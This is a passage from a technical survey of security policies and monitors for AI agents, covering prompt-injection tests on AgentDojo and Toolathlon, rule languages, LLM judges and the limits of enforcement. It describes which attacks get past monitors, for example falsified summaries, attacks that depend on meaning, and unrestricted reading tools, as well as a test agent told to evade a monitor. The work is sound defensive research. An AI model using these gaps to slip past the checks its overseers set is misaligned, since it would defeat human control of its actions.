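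### Tests against a hijacked agent

Security tests for agents usually plant instructions in an email or web page and count how often the agent follows them, so the result depends on the model's resistance as well as the policy. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every check by a judge passed, and that any part of a policy written from attacker-controlled data permitted everything.

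An attack counted as failed if it needed a tool that the policy never allowed. It counted as successful if the policy allowed AgentDojo's own attack sequence, or if a second agent, given the policy and the goal, found a sequence that worked. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

AgentDojo supplied 97 short tasks, and pairing each with every attacker goal from the same setting gave 949 attacks. The other benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 longer tasks and over 600 tools but no attacker goals, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks that misuse each task's own tools and data. In one task, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire.

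The comparison was with lists of allowed tools. A language model wrote both kinds of policy afresh for each request, so Sapien had no advantage in knowing what the user wanted. (It did have one other advantage, because the model had a chance to correct its Sapien policies but not its tool lists.)

| Model | AgentDojo attacks blocked: tool list | AgentDojo attacks blocked: Sapien | Toolathlon attacks blocked: tool list | Toolathlon attacks blocked: Sapien |
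|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

To save money, Tiffany and colleagues limited the Toolathlon columns to 20 tasks and 40 attacks per model. They ran all 212 attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In that run, tool lists blocked 32.4 per cent of the attacks and Sapien blocked 64.6 per cent.

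The choice of attacks explains much of the gap between the benchmarks. A tool list stops an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the task does not. This is true of many AgentDojo task-attack pairings, but the Toolathlon attacks were designed to use the task's own tools. Even so, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, moving from a tool list to Sapien roughly halved the share of attacks that got through on both benchmarks, from 13.6 to 6.6 per cent on AgentDojo and from 67.6 to 35.4 per cent on the full Toolathlon suite.

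This improvement reduced task completion only slightly. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy, depending on the model. With tool lists, they completed up to two fewer. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and in 45 with no policy.

Sapien also beat tool lists on task success in the full Toolathlon suite and for two of the four models on AgentDojo. Tool lists check much less, but a coarse policy is permissive only if its author is willing to permit the mixed cells. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model that wrote the tool list left out `send_email` because unrestricted sending could leak data, so the task, which required a reply, failed. Sapien's policy removed this false block by splitting the mixed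 cell. It postponed the decision until the assistant had read the email, then allowed a message only to that email's sender.

Tiffany and colleagues give another reason, which is that the agent can read its policy and use the stages in it as a guide to what to do next. This benefit does not depend on which behaviours the policy permits. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed about 20 per cent fewer turns with Sapien.

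Sapien's false blocks were most harmful when the agent had no other way to finish the task. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84 per cent of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denied calls led to an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. The faulty condition in AgentDojo usually applied to the payment or email that the task required.

### What still got through

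Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to stop (82.1 per cent on AgentDojo and 84 per cent on Toolathlon) depended on what a text meant. Usually the harm was in something the agent wrote, such as a file or a message. In the case of the falsified interview summary, for example, every call can have the right tool, order and destination, because the agent is supposed to read the feedback and write the summary file. In the other attacks that depended on meaning, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from a source that the attacker controlled.

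One AgentDojo goal accounts for 36 per cent of successful attacks on the benchmark. It requires only that the agent include a certain sentence in its output. The agent can do this in its final answer without calling a tool, so no monitor of tool calls could prevent it.

These percentages do not measure how often a judge would fail in practice, because the test assumed that every judge check passed. In the interview task, a policy could give a judge both the feedback and the proposed summary, which is enough to detect that a rejection has become a recommendation. There is no way to recognise a faithful summary with ordinary code, but a judge that was right only some of the time would still stop some of these attacks. If an attacker fooled the judge, the rest of the policy would still apply, so a false summary might reach Alice but could not go to anyone else.

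The other successful attacks had more ordinary causes. On Toolathlon, 16 per cent of them worked because the model had not written as strict a policy as the language allowed, often specifying a file's folder but not its name. On AgentDojo, only 1.8 per cent worked for this reason, while 16.1 per cent exploited unrestricted reading. For example, one attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular web address. Sapien often leaves reading tools unrestricted so that the agent can look for what it needs. A stricter policy would stop these attacks but might block legitimate browsing.

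Hong and colleagues examined written rules for narrow agents and judged that code could not enforce a partly similar set of requirements. These concerned the agent's tone, invented information, set procedures in a conversation, and common sense. Redesigning the agent could make some of them enforceable. For example, a developer could make sure that a booking agent asks for customer details before trip details by splitting it into two agents that run one after the other.

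### Better rules over the same data

Many useful rules need only a slightly better notation, although recognising a faithful summary is hard in any language. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) measured this on 49 policies that other people had written, taken from the Gatekeeper library. Chernov tried to express them in the rule language of Brain API, a system that chooses how to carry out a request and rejects options that break a policy. The Gatekeeper policies check proposed configurations for Kubernetes, which runs software in isolated packages called containers.

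Brain API's original rules could compare one field with one value, subject to an optional condition. They could express only 3 of the 49 policies. Most of the others applied to collections, as in "every container must come from an approved source", and a configuration can list any number of containers. Chernov added "all", "any" and tests for list membership, after which the language could express 28 of the 49. The other 21 needed counting, sums or general text patterns.

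Chernov also compared the system's decisions with the verdicts published in the library. At first they agreed in 37 of 42 cases. All five disagreements involved rules with exemptions, such as one that denies any container with special privileges unless it is on an approved list. Suppose container A has special privileges and an exemption, while container B has neither. This configuration is acceptable, but a rule that checks separately whether some container has privileges and whether some container lacks an exemption will deny it, because A meets the first condition and B meets the second. Once Chernov made it possible to require that both conditions apply to the same container, all 42 decisions agreed.

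These gains came from the language alone. The configurations already listed the containers and their privileges, so Chernov did not have to give the policy any new information.

Rules in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what, were harder to translate. The extended grammar could express only 8 of 35 conditions in Cedar's published examples. The main obstacle, which affected 24 of 35 statements, was the need to compare attributes of two things, for instance to check that the person requesting a document owns it. Brain API could compare a field only with a constant. A refund policy needs the same kind of comparison to match a payee against the payment history.

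Brain API agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests from one Cedar example about a streaming service. The other three were false blocks, caused by time-limited permissions that Chernov could not express. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so leaving out a permission makes a policy stricter. Gatekeeper instead admits anything that no rule forbids, so leaving out a prohibition there would cause misses.

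### Text patterns and intent

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) divides dangerous actions into two kinds. Some contain a telltale piece of text, such as the command `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer. Others look just like harmless actions and differ only in intent. Yang argues that rules "by construction" cannot distinguish the second kind from harmless actions, however many rules someone writes.

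To test this, Yang started with 170 existing rules and wrote an additional set for cloud services, Kubernetes, and automated software builds and tests. The test used 189 new actions that were not used to write the rules. Each action received one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send to a human for review. In the table, a warning on a harmless action counts as a false flag, and a warning on a dangerous one counts as a miss because the action still goes ahead.

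| Method | Correct verdicts | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Original and additional rules | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek as judge | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The additional rules raised accuracy only from 48 to 56 per cent, but they cut misses by over a third without increasing the share of harmless actions flagged. Accuracy did not change in three categories: databases (29 per cent, compared with 86 for Opus), monitoring (59 compared with 78) and software packages (50 compared with 80).

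Yang takes the three flat results as proof of a structural limit. However, five of the eight categories are labelled in the results as dependent on intent, and the rules improved in the other two of those five, from 52 to 65 per cent for network traffic and from 36 to 48 per cent for automated software deployment. The categories are also small, averaging about 24 actions each, so a single action can change a score by several percentage points.

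The five examples that Yang uses to explain the limit do not support it either. Each pairs a harmless action with a harmful one.

| Harmless action | Harmful action | What a rule could check |
|---|---|---|
| Send usage data to the team's monitoring service | Send login credentials to an attacker | Whether the destination is approved |
| Upload a file to company storage | Upload stolen secrets to the attacker's folder in the same storage | The folder, and whether the agent has read any secrets |
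| Fetch 100 rows from a database | Export a whole table through an outside program | The type of query and its row limit |
| Read a stored password to fix a fault | Read the same password to steal it | Nothing in the command |
| Install a well-known package | Install a malicious package with a similar name | Whether the package is on an approved list |

In four of the five pairs, the actions differ in their destination, content or name, and a rule with access to these facts could treat the actions differently. Yang's rules are much narrower. Yang's earlier paper on the system defines each rule as a text pattern, the types of action it applies to, and a verdict. A separate component checks for seven known sequences of dangerous steps, but it made no difference in the earlier tests because Yang tested each action in isolation. The experiments therefore show the limits of one set of text patterns,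 but provide little evidence about policies that use the payee, the history or an approved list.

Yang is right that such facts can be hard to turn into rules. An attacker can send stolen data to an approved destination. A query can export a table in many ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always be incomplete. A rule that permits only simple queries returning up to 100 rows avoids the need for such a list, but it will block some legitimate work.

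The password pair is different because the two commands are identical strings. As Yang puts it, "no function of that string can separate them". This mixed-cell argument applies to judges as well as rules. However well a judge understands language, it can't distinguish the two cases from the command alone and needs other information, such as the user's request. In Yang's system, the judge reads the action in context, while the rules match patterns in the command and its parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the judge's advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from extra information.

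Yang's attempt to reuse the judge's past verdicts failed for a similar reason. The system gave each new action the verdict of the most similar earlier one, but the closest match to an attack was often its harmless counterpart. The reused verdicts were right only about 58 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

The rules beat the judges on an older, more familiar set of 630 actions, giving the correct verdict 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for the best judge. Some of this lead arose because Yang had added rules whenever one of these actions exposed a gap. Combining the two methods worked best. Allowing Sonnet to make the rules' verdict stricter, but only when it was confident, raised accuracy to 98.3 per cent and cut misses from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent, while the share of harmless actions flagged stayed at 2.1 per cent.

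An earlier combination without the confidence requirement had been less successful. It used DeepSeek to check every action the rules had not blocked. On a set of 300 actions, this cut misses from 5.4 to 0.8 per cent but raised false flags from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent. DeepSeek often flagged routine work, such as copying files to a test server. Yang attributes this to missing context, since DeepSeek had no information about which servers were for testing or what the project's policy allowed.

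## What greater expressiveness costs in analysis and enforcement

A richer language lets an author state more rules, but the author may no longer be able to work out in advance what those rules allow. Some requirements are easy to write down but impossible for a monitor to enforce. A policy can have either problem without the other.

### Whether a right can leak

The classic result about analysis concerns permissions that users can pass on to one another. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modelled an operating system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each thing a subject might access, including other subjects. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or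 destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

An administrator wants to know whether a right can leak, that is, whether some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the access matrix that lacked it before. Checking a single command is easy, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands, whether such a sequence exists.

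Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite list of instructions. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the subject's rights over itself record the symbol on that square. An "own" right links each square to the next. One more right marks where the machine is and what state it is in. If the tape reads 1, 0, 1 and the machine is on the second square in state $q$, the table looks like this:

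| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | own | |
| $s_2$ | | 0, $q$ | own |
| $s_3$ | | | 1, end |

Suppose one of the machine's instructions applies when it reads 0 in state $q$, and makes it write 1, move right and enter state $p$. The matching command is:

```
move_right(s, next):
    if q and 0 are in [s, s] and own is in [s, next]:
        delete q and 0 from [s, s]
        enter 1 in [s, s]
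        enter p in [next, next]
```

When the machine moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject. The right that represents the halting state therefore leaks exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every Turing machine.

Restricting the commands makes the question decidable. If no command can create a subject or object, the table has only finitely many possible contents, so a search must end, though it may take a very long time. Leaks are also decidable if each command performs only one operation. This rules out `move_right`, which needs four operations, but it also rules out a command users need, which creates a file and makes the user its owner, because that takes two.

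### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor doesn't have to answer questions about all possible sequences. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed in 2006 that this lets a monitor enforce some properties of programs that no algorithm can decide, such as "never pays a stranger", the earlier example for Rice's theorem. Static analysis, they showed, can enforce exactly those properties that an algorithm can decide in advance.

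Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also hold actions back and insert them later. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray examines what remains enforceable for agents, whose actions often cannot be undone. The monitor in this model sees the actions that have already taken effect and the one the agent proposes, and it must allow, block or replace the proposed action before it takes effect.

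Ray requires the monitor to stop every violation of the policy before it takes effect (no misses) and never to interfere with a run that complies (no false blocks). Both errors are defined against the written policy rather than the safe set, so a monitor can meet both requirements perfectly while enforcing a bad policy.

Ray proves that a monitor can meet both demands exactly when the policy is a safety property that some run satisfies and an algorithm can determine whether a finite sequence of actions has already violated it. These conditions are sufficient because the monitor can check whether each proposed action would complete a violation and, if so, block it.

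For the other half, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless run violates it, even though at every step the run could still have gone on to comply. The monitor's history at each step is also the start of a compliant run, so the monitor has to allow the next action. It therefore allows the entire violating run.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is such a policy. If the monitor blocks a payment the agent proposes, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come next. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the monitor cannot retrieve the money. Ray shows that letting the monitor replace actions or choose at random does not help.

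An edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding the payment back until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the agent can confirm a payment that hasn't happened yet. If the agent has to wait for the payee to acknowledge the money, the agent and the automaton will wait for each other forever.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but enforcing it may not achieve what the user wanted. Suppose a confirmation must be among the ten actions after a payment. The monitor can allow nine other actions and then block everything except a confirmation. An agent that never confirms still formally complies with the policy, even though the payment has already gone through. A deadline in minutes would be harder to enforce, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

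Other requirements cannot be judged from a single run. One example is the requirement that a secret have no influence on what the agent reveals. Checking this means asking whether the agent's output would have been the same if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that enforces a weaker rule by removing protected fields from a company's database records before the agent receives them. In the paper's tests, four final answers still contained an exact protected value that had never reached the agent. In another trial, the agent used the number of rows left after filtering to learn about the hidden data.

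### Rules that nobody can check in advance

A policy that is easy to enforce can be impossible to analyse. The most basic check on a rule is whether it can ever fire, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can perform this check for every policy with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero.

The proof uses programs whose only data are two whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a number, or test whether it is zero and subtract 1 if it is not, and each instruction determines the next. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts.

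Ray turns any program of this kind into a policy. Whenever the agent performs an action called `tick`, the policy carries out the program's next instruction on its own two counters. The policy forbids any `tick` that would bring the program to its halt instruction. The rule can therefore fire exactly when the program halts. (A second action, `safe`, switches the rule off permanently, so the agent always has some way to comply.)

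Enforcing this policy takes almost no work because the monitor only adds 1, subtracts 1 or checks for zero at each `tick`. Only the question about all future runs is undecidable. Counters on a real computer have a maximum size, but two 64-bit counters still have $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) combinations of values, far too many to search.

This policy is contrived, but ordinary rules can use the same features. For example, a running balance that increases with payments and decreases with refunds is a counter that can go down. Ray therefore identifies a class of policies in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers.

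Suppose the agent may send each recipient at most 100 dollars in total, in whole dollars. A total can never fall, so an analysis can treat all totals over 100 alike. It needs only 102 values (0 to 100, and "over 100"). If totals could fall, the analysis would have to distinguish 101 from 5,000.

The number of recipients is unlimited, but the analysis has to consider only one. If some run exceeds the cap for Maya, deleting every payment to anyone else leaves a run that still exceeds it. With these two simplifications, deciding whether a rule can fire is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the policy, although the time may grow exponentially.

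The class includes caps for each recipient, daily quotas, rules that require a login before access, and rules that forbid sending anything after the user withdraws permission. For a daily quota, the policy can start a new counter each day instead of resetting one at midnight, provided that a trusted clock supplies the date.

The ban on comparing one counter with another is essential, because two counters that only go up can simulate one that goes up and down if they can be compared. If counter $A$ records everything added to a balance and counter $B$ everything subtracted, the balance is $A - B$, which is zero when $A = B$. The rule "Total refunds may not exceed total payments" falls outside the class because it compares two counters. That particular rule may still be easy to analyse, but a tool that accepts all rules of this form is not guaranteed to produce an answer.

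### Proving properties of one stateful policy

A policy author usually needs answers about one policy, not every policy the language can express. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to agents that run shell commands. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Only the second upload is a leak, and it can't be detected from the text of the command.

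Tether labels each file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order of confidentiality. A copy takes on the label of its source, so the report becomes Sensitive and the monitor denies the second upload. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests.

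Sistla and colleagues wrote the 24-rule policy for their experiments in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that if the agent's context (the text the model works from) contains no Secret data at the start, none ever enters it.

The proof uses Tether's context label, which is the highest label of anything the agent has read. Suppose this label is at most Sensitive. Only reading local data and receiving data from the network can change it, and the policy denies both when the data is Secret. If the policy permits either action, the new label is the higher of the old label and the data's label, so it is also at most Sensitive. The label therefore stays at most Sensitive after any number of actions.

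A language model writes these proofs and Lean checks them. If a property is false, the model searches for a sequence of actions that violates it. It may find neither a proof nor a counterexample before its search budget runs out, whereas an algorithm for Ray's restricted class always reaches an answer, given enough time.

The proofs cover only abstract actions. If Tether mistranslates a system call, a file can end up with too low a label, and the monitor may permit a leak that the policy forbids. Sistla and colleagues looked for such errors with randomly generated file operations and with an agent they told to evade the monitor. An early version overlooked hard links, which give one file two names. Over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero.

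The translation also over-approximates the set of data flows. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if none did. A text search of the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all and blocks what it does next.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. For comparison, they gave the same policy to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

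| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the same policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether did better on misses and slightly worse on false blocks. Of its 74 false blocks, 50 stopped the agent from making edits to protected files when the task had not asked for those edits, and an owner might well want to stop them. But the comparison includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. In 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other, recognising the harm required understanding content, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so its error rates may be higher on new tasks.

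### What analysis of Cedar policies can establish

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it could not express Tether's rule about the copied inventory by itself. In return, much of the analysis is automatic. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, supplied with Cedar, that translates policies into logical formulas. For the part of the language it supports, the tool can decide whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether a policy permits anything at all. If the first policy permits a request that the second does not, the tool gives an example. An administrator could use this to confirm that a revised policy grants no new access, without having to think of the right test cases.

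All these checks compare one formal object with another, but the owner's intent is not a formal object. Millstone and colleagues, who use Cedar in their proxy, note that analysis can detect conflicting rules, rules that have no effect, and policies that deny everything. It cannot show whether the rules are the ones the organisation wanted. A policy that accidentally lets all of a company's employees read everyone's salary may pass every check.

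Vatsa and colleagues try to make the intent formal one small piece at a time. In their example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Members of her band and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. From statements like these, AutoCedar builds floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must permit, and ceilings, which limit what it may permit. For a floor $F$ and a ceiling $C$ on the same kind of request, the final policy $P$ must satisfy

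$$F \subseteq P \subseteq C.$$

AutoCedar calculates these bounds from small pieces that a person or a language model approves. A second model then writes the policy, and Cedar's tools check it against the bounds. Any request that the requirements leave undecided lies between the floor and the ceiling, and the policy may permit or deny it.

An error in the vocabulary can survive all of this. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band could download the album. The floor, the ceiling and the policy would contain the same mistake, so they would be consistent with one another. In the terms used earlier, the musician's drummer and a stranger's drummer share a mixed cell. When Vatsa and colleagues ran the example, the model avoided this by giving each album a band and each band a list of members. If it had chosen the role instead, only the review of the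 vocabulary could have caught the error.

In an evaluation with 200 known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. A second evaluation used 316 access requests drawn from written requirements in healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly, so 46 of its 48 failures were requests the vocabulary could not express. When the model wrote policies directly, the vocabulary could express 253 requests, but the policies decided only 109 of them correctly.

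### Errors in translating requirements

A mistake in writing a policy can cause misses or false blocks even if the cells are fine enough and the language can describe the safe set exactly. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) regard translation from ordinary language as the main bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. They argue that checking a plan against a wrong specification gives false assurance, since the checker may pass an unsafe plan.

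The figures come from a benchmark introduced in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). A model reads a description of a puzzle, such as how some blocks are stacked and how they should end up, and translates it into the planning language. The benchmark then tests whether the translation is equivalent to the correct version. GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent without training for the task, and the best model trained for it, Gemma 2 27B, scored 34.2 per cent.

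GPT-4o's other scores are more informative for policies. Of its translations, 96.1 per cent were grammatically valid, and a planner could solve 94.4 per cent. About 70 per cent of the translations were solvable but described the wrong problem. Checking only that the planner accepted the file and found a plan would not have revealed these errors.

The low scores are weak evidence of how often today's models write bad policies, because the tested models date from 2024 and the benchmark covers three artificial puzzle domains. A description often contains dozens of facts, and one wrong fact can make the whole translation incorrect. The models also tended to add type declarations that these versions of the puzzles do not use, probably because other versions in their training data do. This mistake does not come from misunderstanding the description, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues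 ignored it. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

Tests on access-control policies are more relevant. Vatsa and colleagues cite earlier results in which models without step-by-step reasoning generated policies equivalent to the correct ones 45.8 per cent of the time, while reasoning models did so 93.7 per cent of the time. In their own evaluation, 66.0 per cent of directly generated policies were equivalent. The rate depends on the model and the test, but even in the best of these results, about one policy in 16 was wrong.

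Errors in generated policies are difficult to find. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system, Text2NGAC, which ran five automatic tests on the policies it generated, looking for problems such as duplicate rules and rules that both allow and deny the same access. When researchers deliberately put errors into correct policies, the tests caught only 9.2 per cent of the errors. Suppose a hospital's written policy lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier, but the formal rule grants access to the whole record. The rule doesn't contradict or duplicate another, so only a comparison with the original sentence would reveal the error.

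*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why nobody can fully automate that comparison. An ideal test would show that the text and the formal policy give the same decision in every situation. But the text is ambiguous, and the meaning of words such as "sensitive" depends on context, so any program that judges whether the two agree can be wrong. The paper proposes restricting the form of both the text and the policy to make this judgement more reliable. It also proposes looking for ways to bound how far a policy can depart from the text when exact agreement isn't achievable.

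## Missing information and the lowest error rates any rule can reach

A policy can match its author's intentions exactly and still make mistakes, because the facts it uses may not separate every safe behaviour from every unsafe one. The minimum number of mistakes depends on how common safe and unsafe behaviour are within each cell. In the example of the thousand payments, blocking every payment of 500 dollars or more lets through 20 of the 50 thefts, a miss rate of 40 per cent, and stops 50 of the 950 appropriate payments, a false-block rate of 5.3 per cent.

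A monitor can reach other combinations of the two error rates by blocking some payments at random. If it blocks all the large payments and a random half of the small ones, on average it misses 10 thefts (20 per cent) and blocks 500 appropriate payments (52.6 per cent).

The error frontier is the lowest false-block rate attainable at each miss rate, given the information the monitor has. If that information is only whether a payment is below 500 dollars, the frontier is two straight lines, one from "permit everything" (100 per cent misses, no false blocks) to the 500-dollar limit, and the other from the limit to a complete ban (no misses, 100 per cent false blocks). Each percentage point cut from the miss rate adds less than 0.1 points of false blocks until the miss rate reaches 40 per cent, and about 2.4 points after that.

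### Why no rule goes below the frontier

The argument goes back to a 1933 result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. A cell's likelihood ratio is the share of all thefts that fall in it divided by the share of all appropriate payments that fall in it. Large payments have a ratio of 11.4 (60 per cent of thefts against 5.3 per cent of appropriate payments), and small payments have a ratio of 0.42. The best rules block the cells with the highest ratios first, because blocking those cells prevents the most thefts for each false block.

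The proof is short. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the shares of thefts and of appropriate payments in cell $x$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability that a rule blocks a payment there. Its miss rate $m$ and false-block rate $f$ are

$$m = 1 - \sum_x \varphi(x)\,p_1(x), \qquad f = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,p_0(x).$$

Now choose a cut-off $c > 0$, and let $\varphi^*$ be a rule that blocks every cell with a ratio above $c$, permits every cell with a ratio below $c$, and may toss a coin when the ratio equals $c$. For any other rule $\varphi$,

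$$\sum_x \big(\varphi^*(x) - \varphi(x)\big)\big(p_1(x) - c\,p_0(x)\big) \geq 0,$$

because the two factors never have opposite signs. Multiplying out gives $m - m^* \geq c\,(f^* - f)$. So if the other rule misses no more thefts than $\varphi^*$ does, it must block at least as many appropriate payments.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray applies this result to monitors for agents and concludes that no "rule, ensemble, or wrapper" using the same information can do better. A vote among a hundred models still depends only on the facts they receive, and perhaps on chance, so some function $\varphi$ describes it. If all hundred receive only "below 500" or "500 or more", the same two lines apply to their vote as to a short program. An ensemble can still improve on a poor judge. If one model reads an email carelessly, five may get closer to what the best possible reader could achieve.

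### What one more fact can change

Suppose the monitor also observes whether the payee appears in the payment history the user referred to. The invented counts used earlier now fall into four cells, listed here in the order the best rules block them.

| Cell | Thefts | Appropriate payments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars or more, payee not in the history | 30 | 5 | 114 |
| Below 500 dollars, payee not in the history | 18 | 30 | 11.4 |
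| Below 500 dollars, payee in the history | 2 | 870 | 0.04 |
| 500 dollars or more, payee in the history | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The new fact lowers the frontier a great deal at most miss rates.

| Miss rate | Lowest false-block rate: amount only | Lowest false-block rate: amount and payee |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 52.6% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 90.5% | 3.7% |
| 0% | 100% | 95.3% |

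The last row hardly improves because two thefts share a cell with 870 appropriate payments. A monitor that must catch every theft therefore has to block those payments too.

Adding information never raises the frontier, since a rule need not use it. David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s extends this to noisy information. If someone could produce one signal from another by dropping or scrambling parts of it, the original signal's frontier is at least as low everywhere as the altered signal's.

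Not every new fact helps. If thefts of any given amount are as likely to fall on each day of the week as appropriate payments of the same amount, then knowing the day changes no likelihood ratio. A fact can also help at some miss rates and not at others. Suppose the monitor now has data on which large payments were made at night, and these include 20 of the 30 large thefts but only 10 of the 50 large appropriate payments. A policy allowed a 60 per cent miss rate can now block only the large payments made at night, which reduces its false-block rate from 3.5 to 1.1 per cent. A policy allowed a miss rate of at most 40 per cent gains nothing, because it has to block all the large payments anyway.

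These results concern the best possible rule, but a particular judge may get worse with more to read, as happened in some of the tests below.

A monitor can also lose information by turning a judge's score into a yes or no too early. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, consider a policy that forbids sending text to an outside service if it draws on a message about a confidential client. The text draws on two messages, and a classifier gives them a 45 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of referring to the client. With a threshold of 50 per cent for each message, both count as harmless and the call goes ahead. But the chance that at least one of them refers to the client is 59 per cent if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70 per cent if they are not. Their monitor keeps the probabilities and compares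 an upper bound on the combined risk with the threshold, so it blocks the call. This method causes some extra false blocks, since the true risk could be as low as 45 per cent.

### How well judges used the information they had

Ray tested 23 judges, from small open models to commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.5, on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, of which 97 were users' tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Each judge scored how likely a text was to break a safety or authorisation policy. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker's goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user's task between 66 and 86 per cent of the time, and model size did not predict how the judges ranked. The judges received no record of earlier steps and no indication of where each text came from, and some of the attackers' goals look like ordinary requests. Missing information is therefore a likely reason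 for the modest results, though Ray does not claim to have shown this.

The experiment also tested a method for choosing a threshold for each judge that would keep the miss rate below a target. The method ranks the scores of known violations. If there are $n$ of them and a new violation comes from the same source, the chance that it scores lower than all of them is at most $1/(n+1)$, so a threshold at the lowest known score guarantees a miss rate no higher than that. Half of the 35 violations, 17 or 18, went into setting the threshold, which gives a guarantee of 5.3 per cent at best. The strictest target was 5 per cent, so at that target the method fell back on blocking everything for all 23 judges.

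That result comes from the sample size and would have been the same even for a perfect judge. The looser targets are more informative. With a target of 10 per cent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the users' own tasks. With a target of 20 per cent, it missed 13.8 per cent, but the margin of error reached 26.4 per cent, so the data were not enough to confirm that it met the target.

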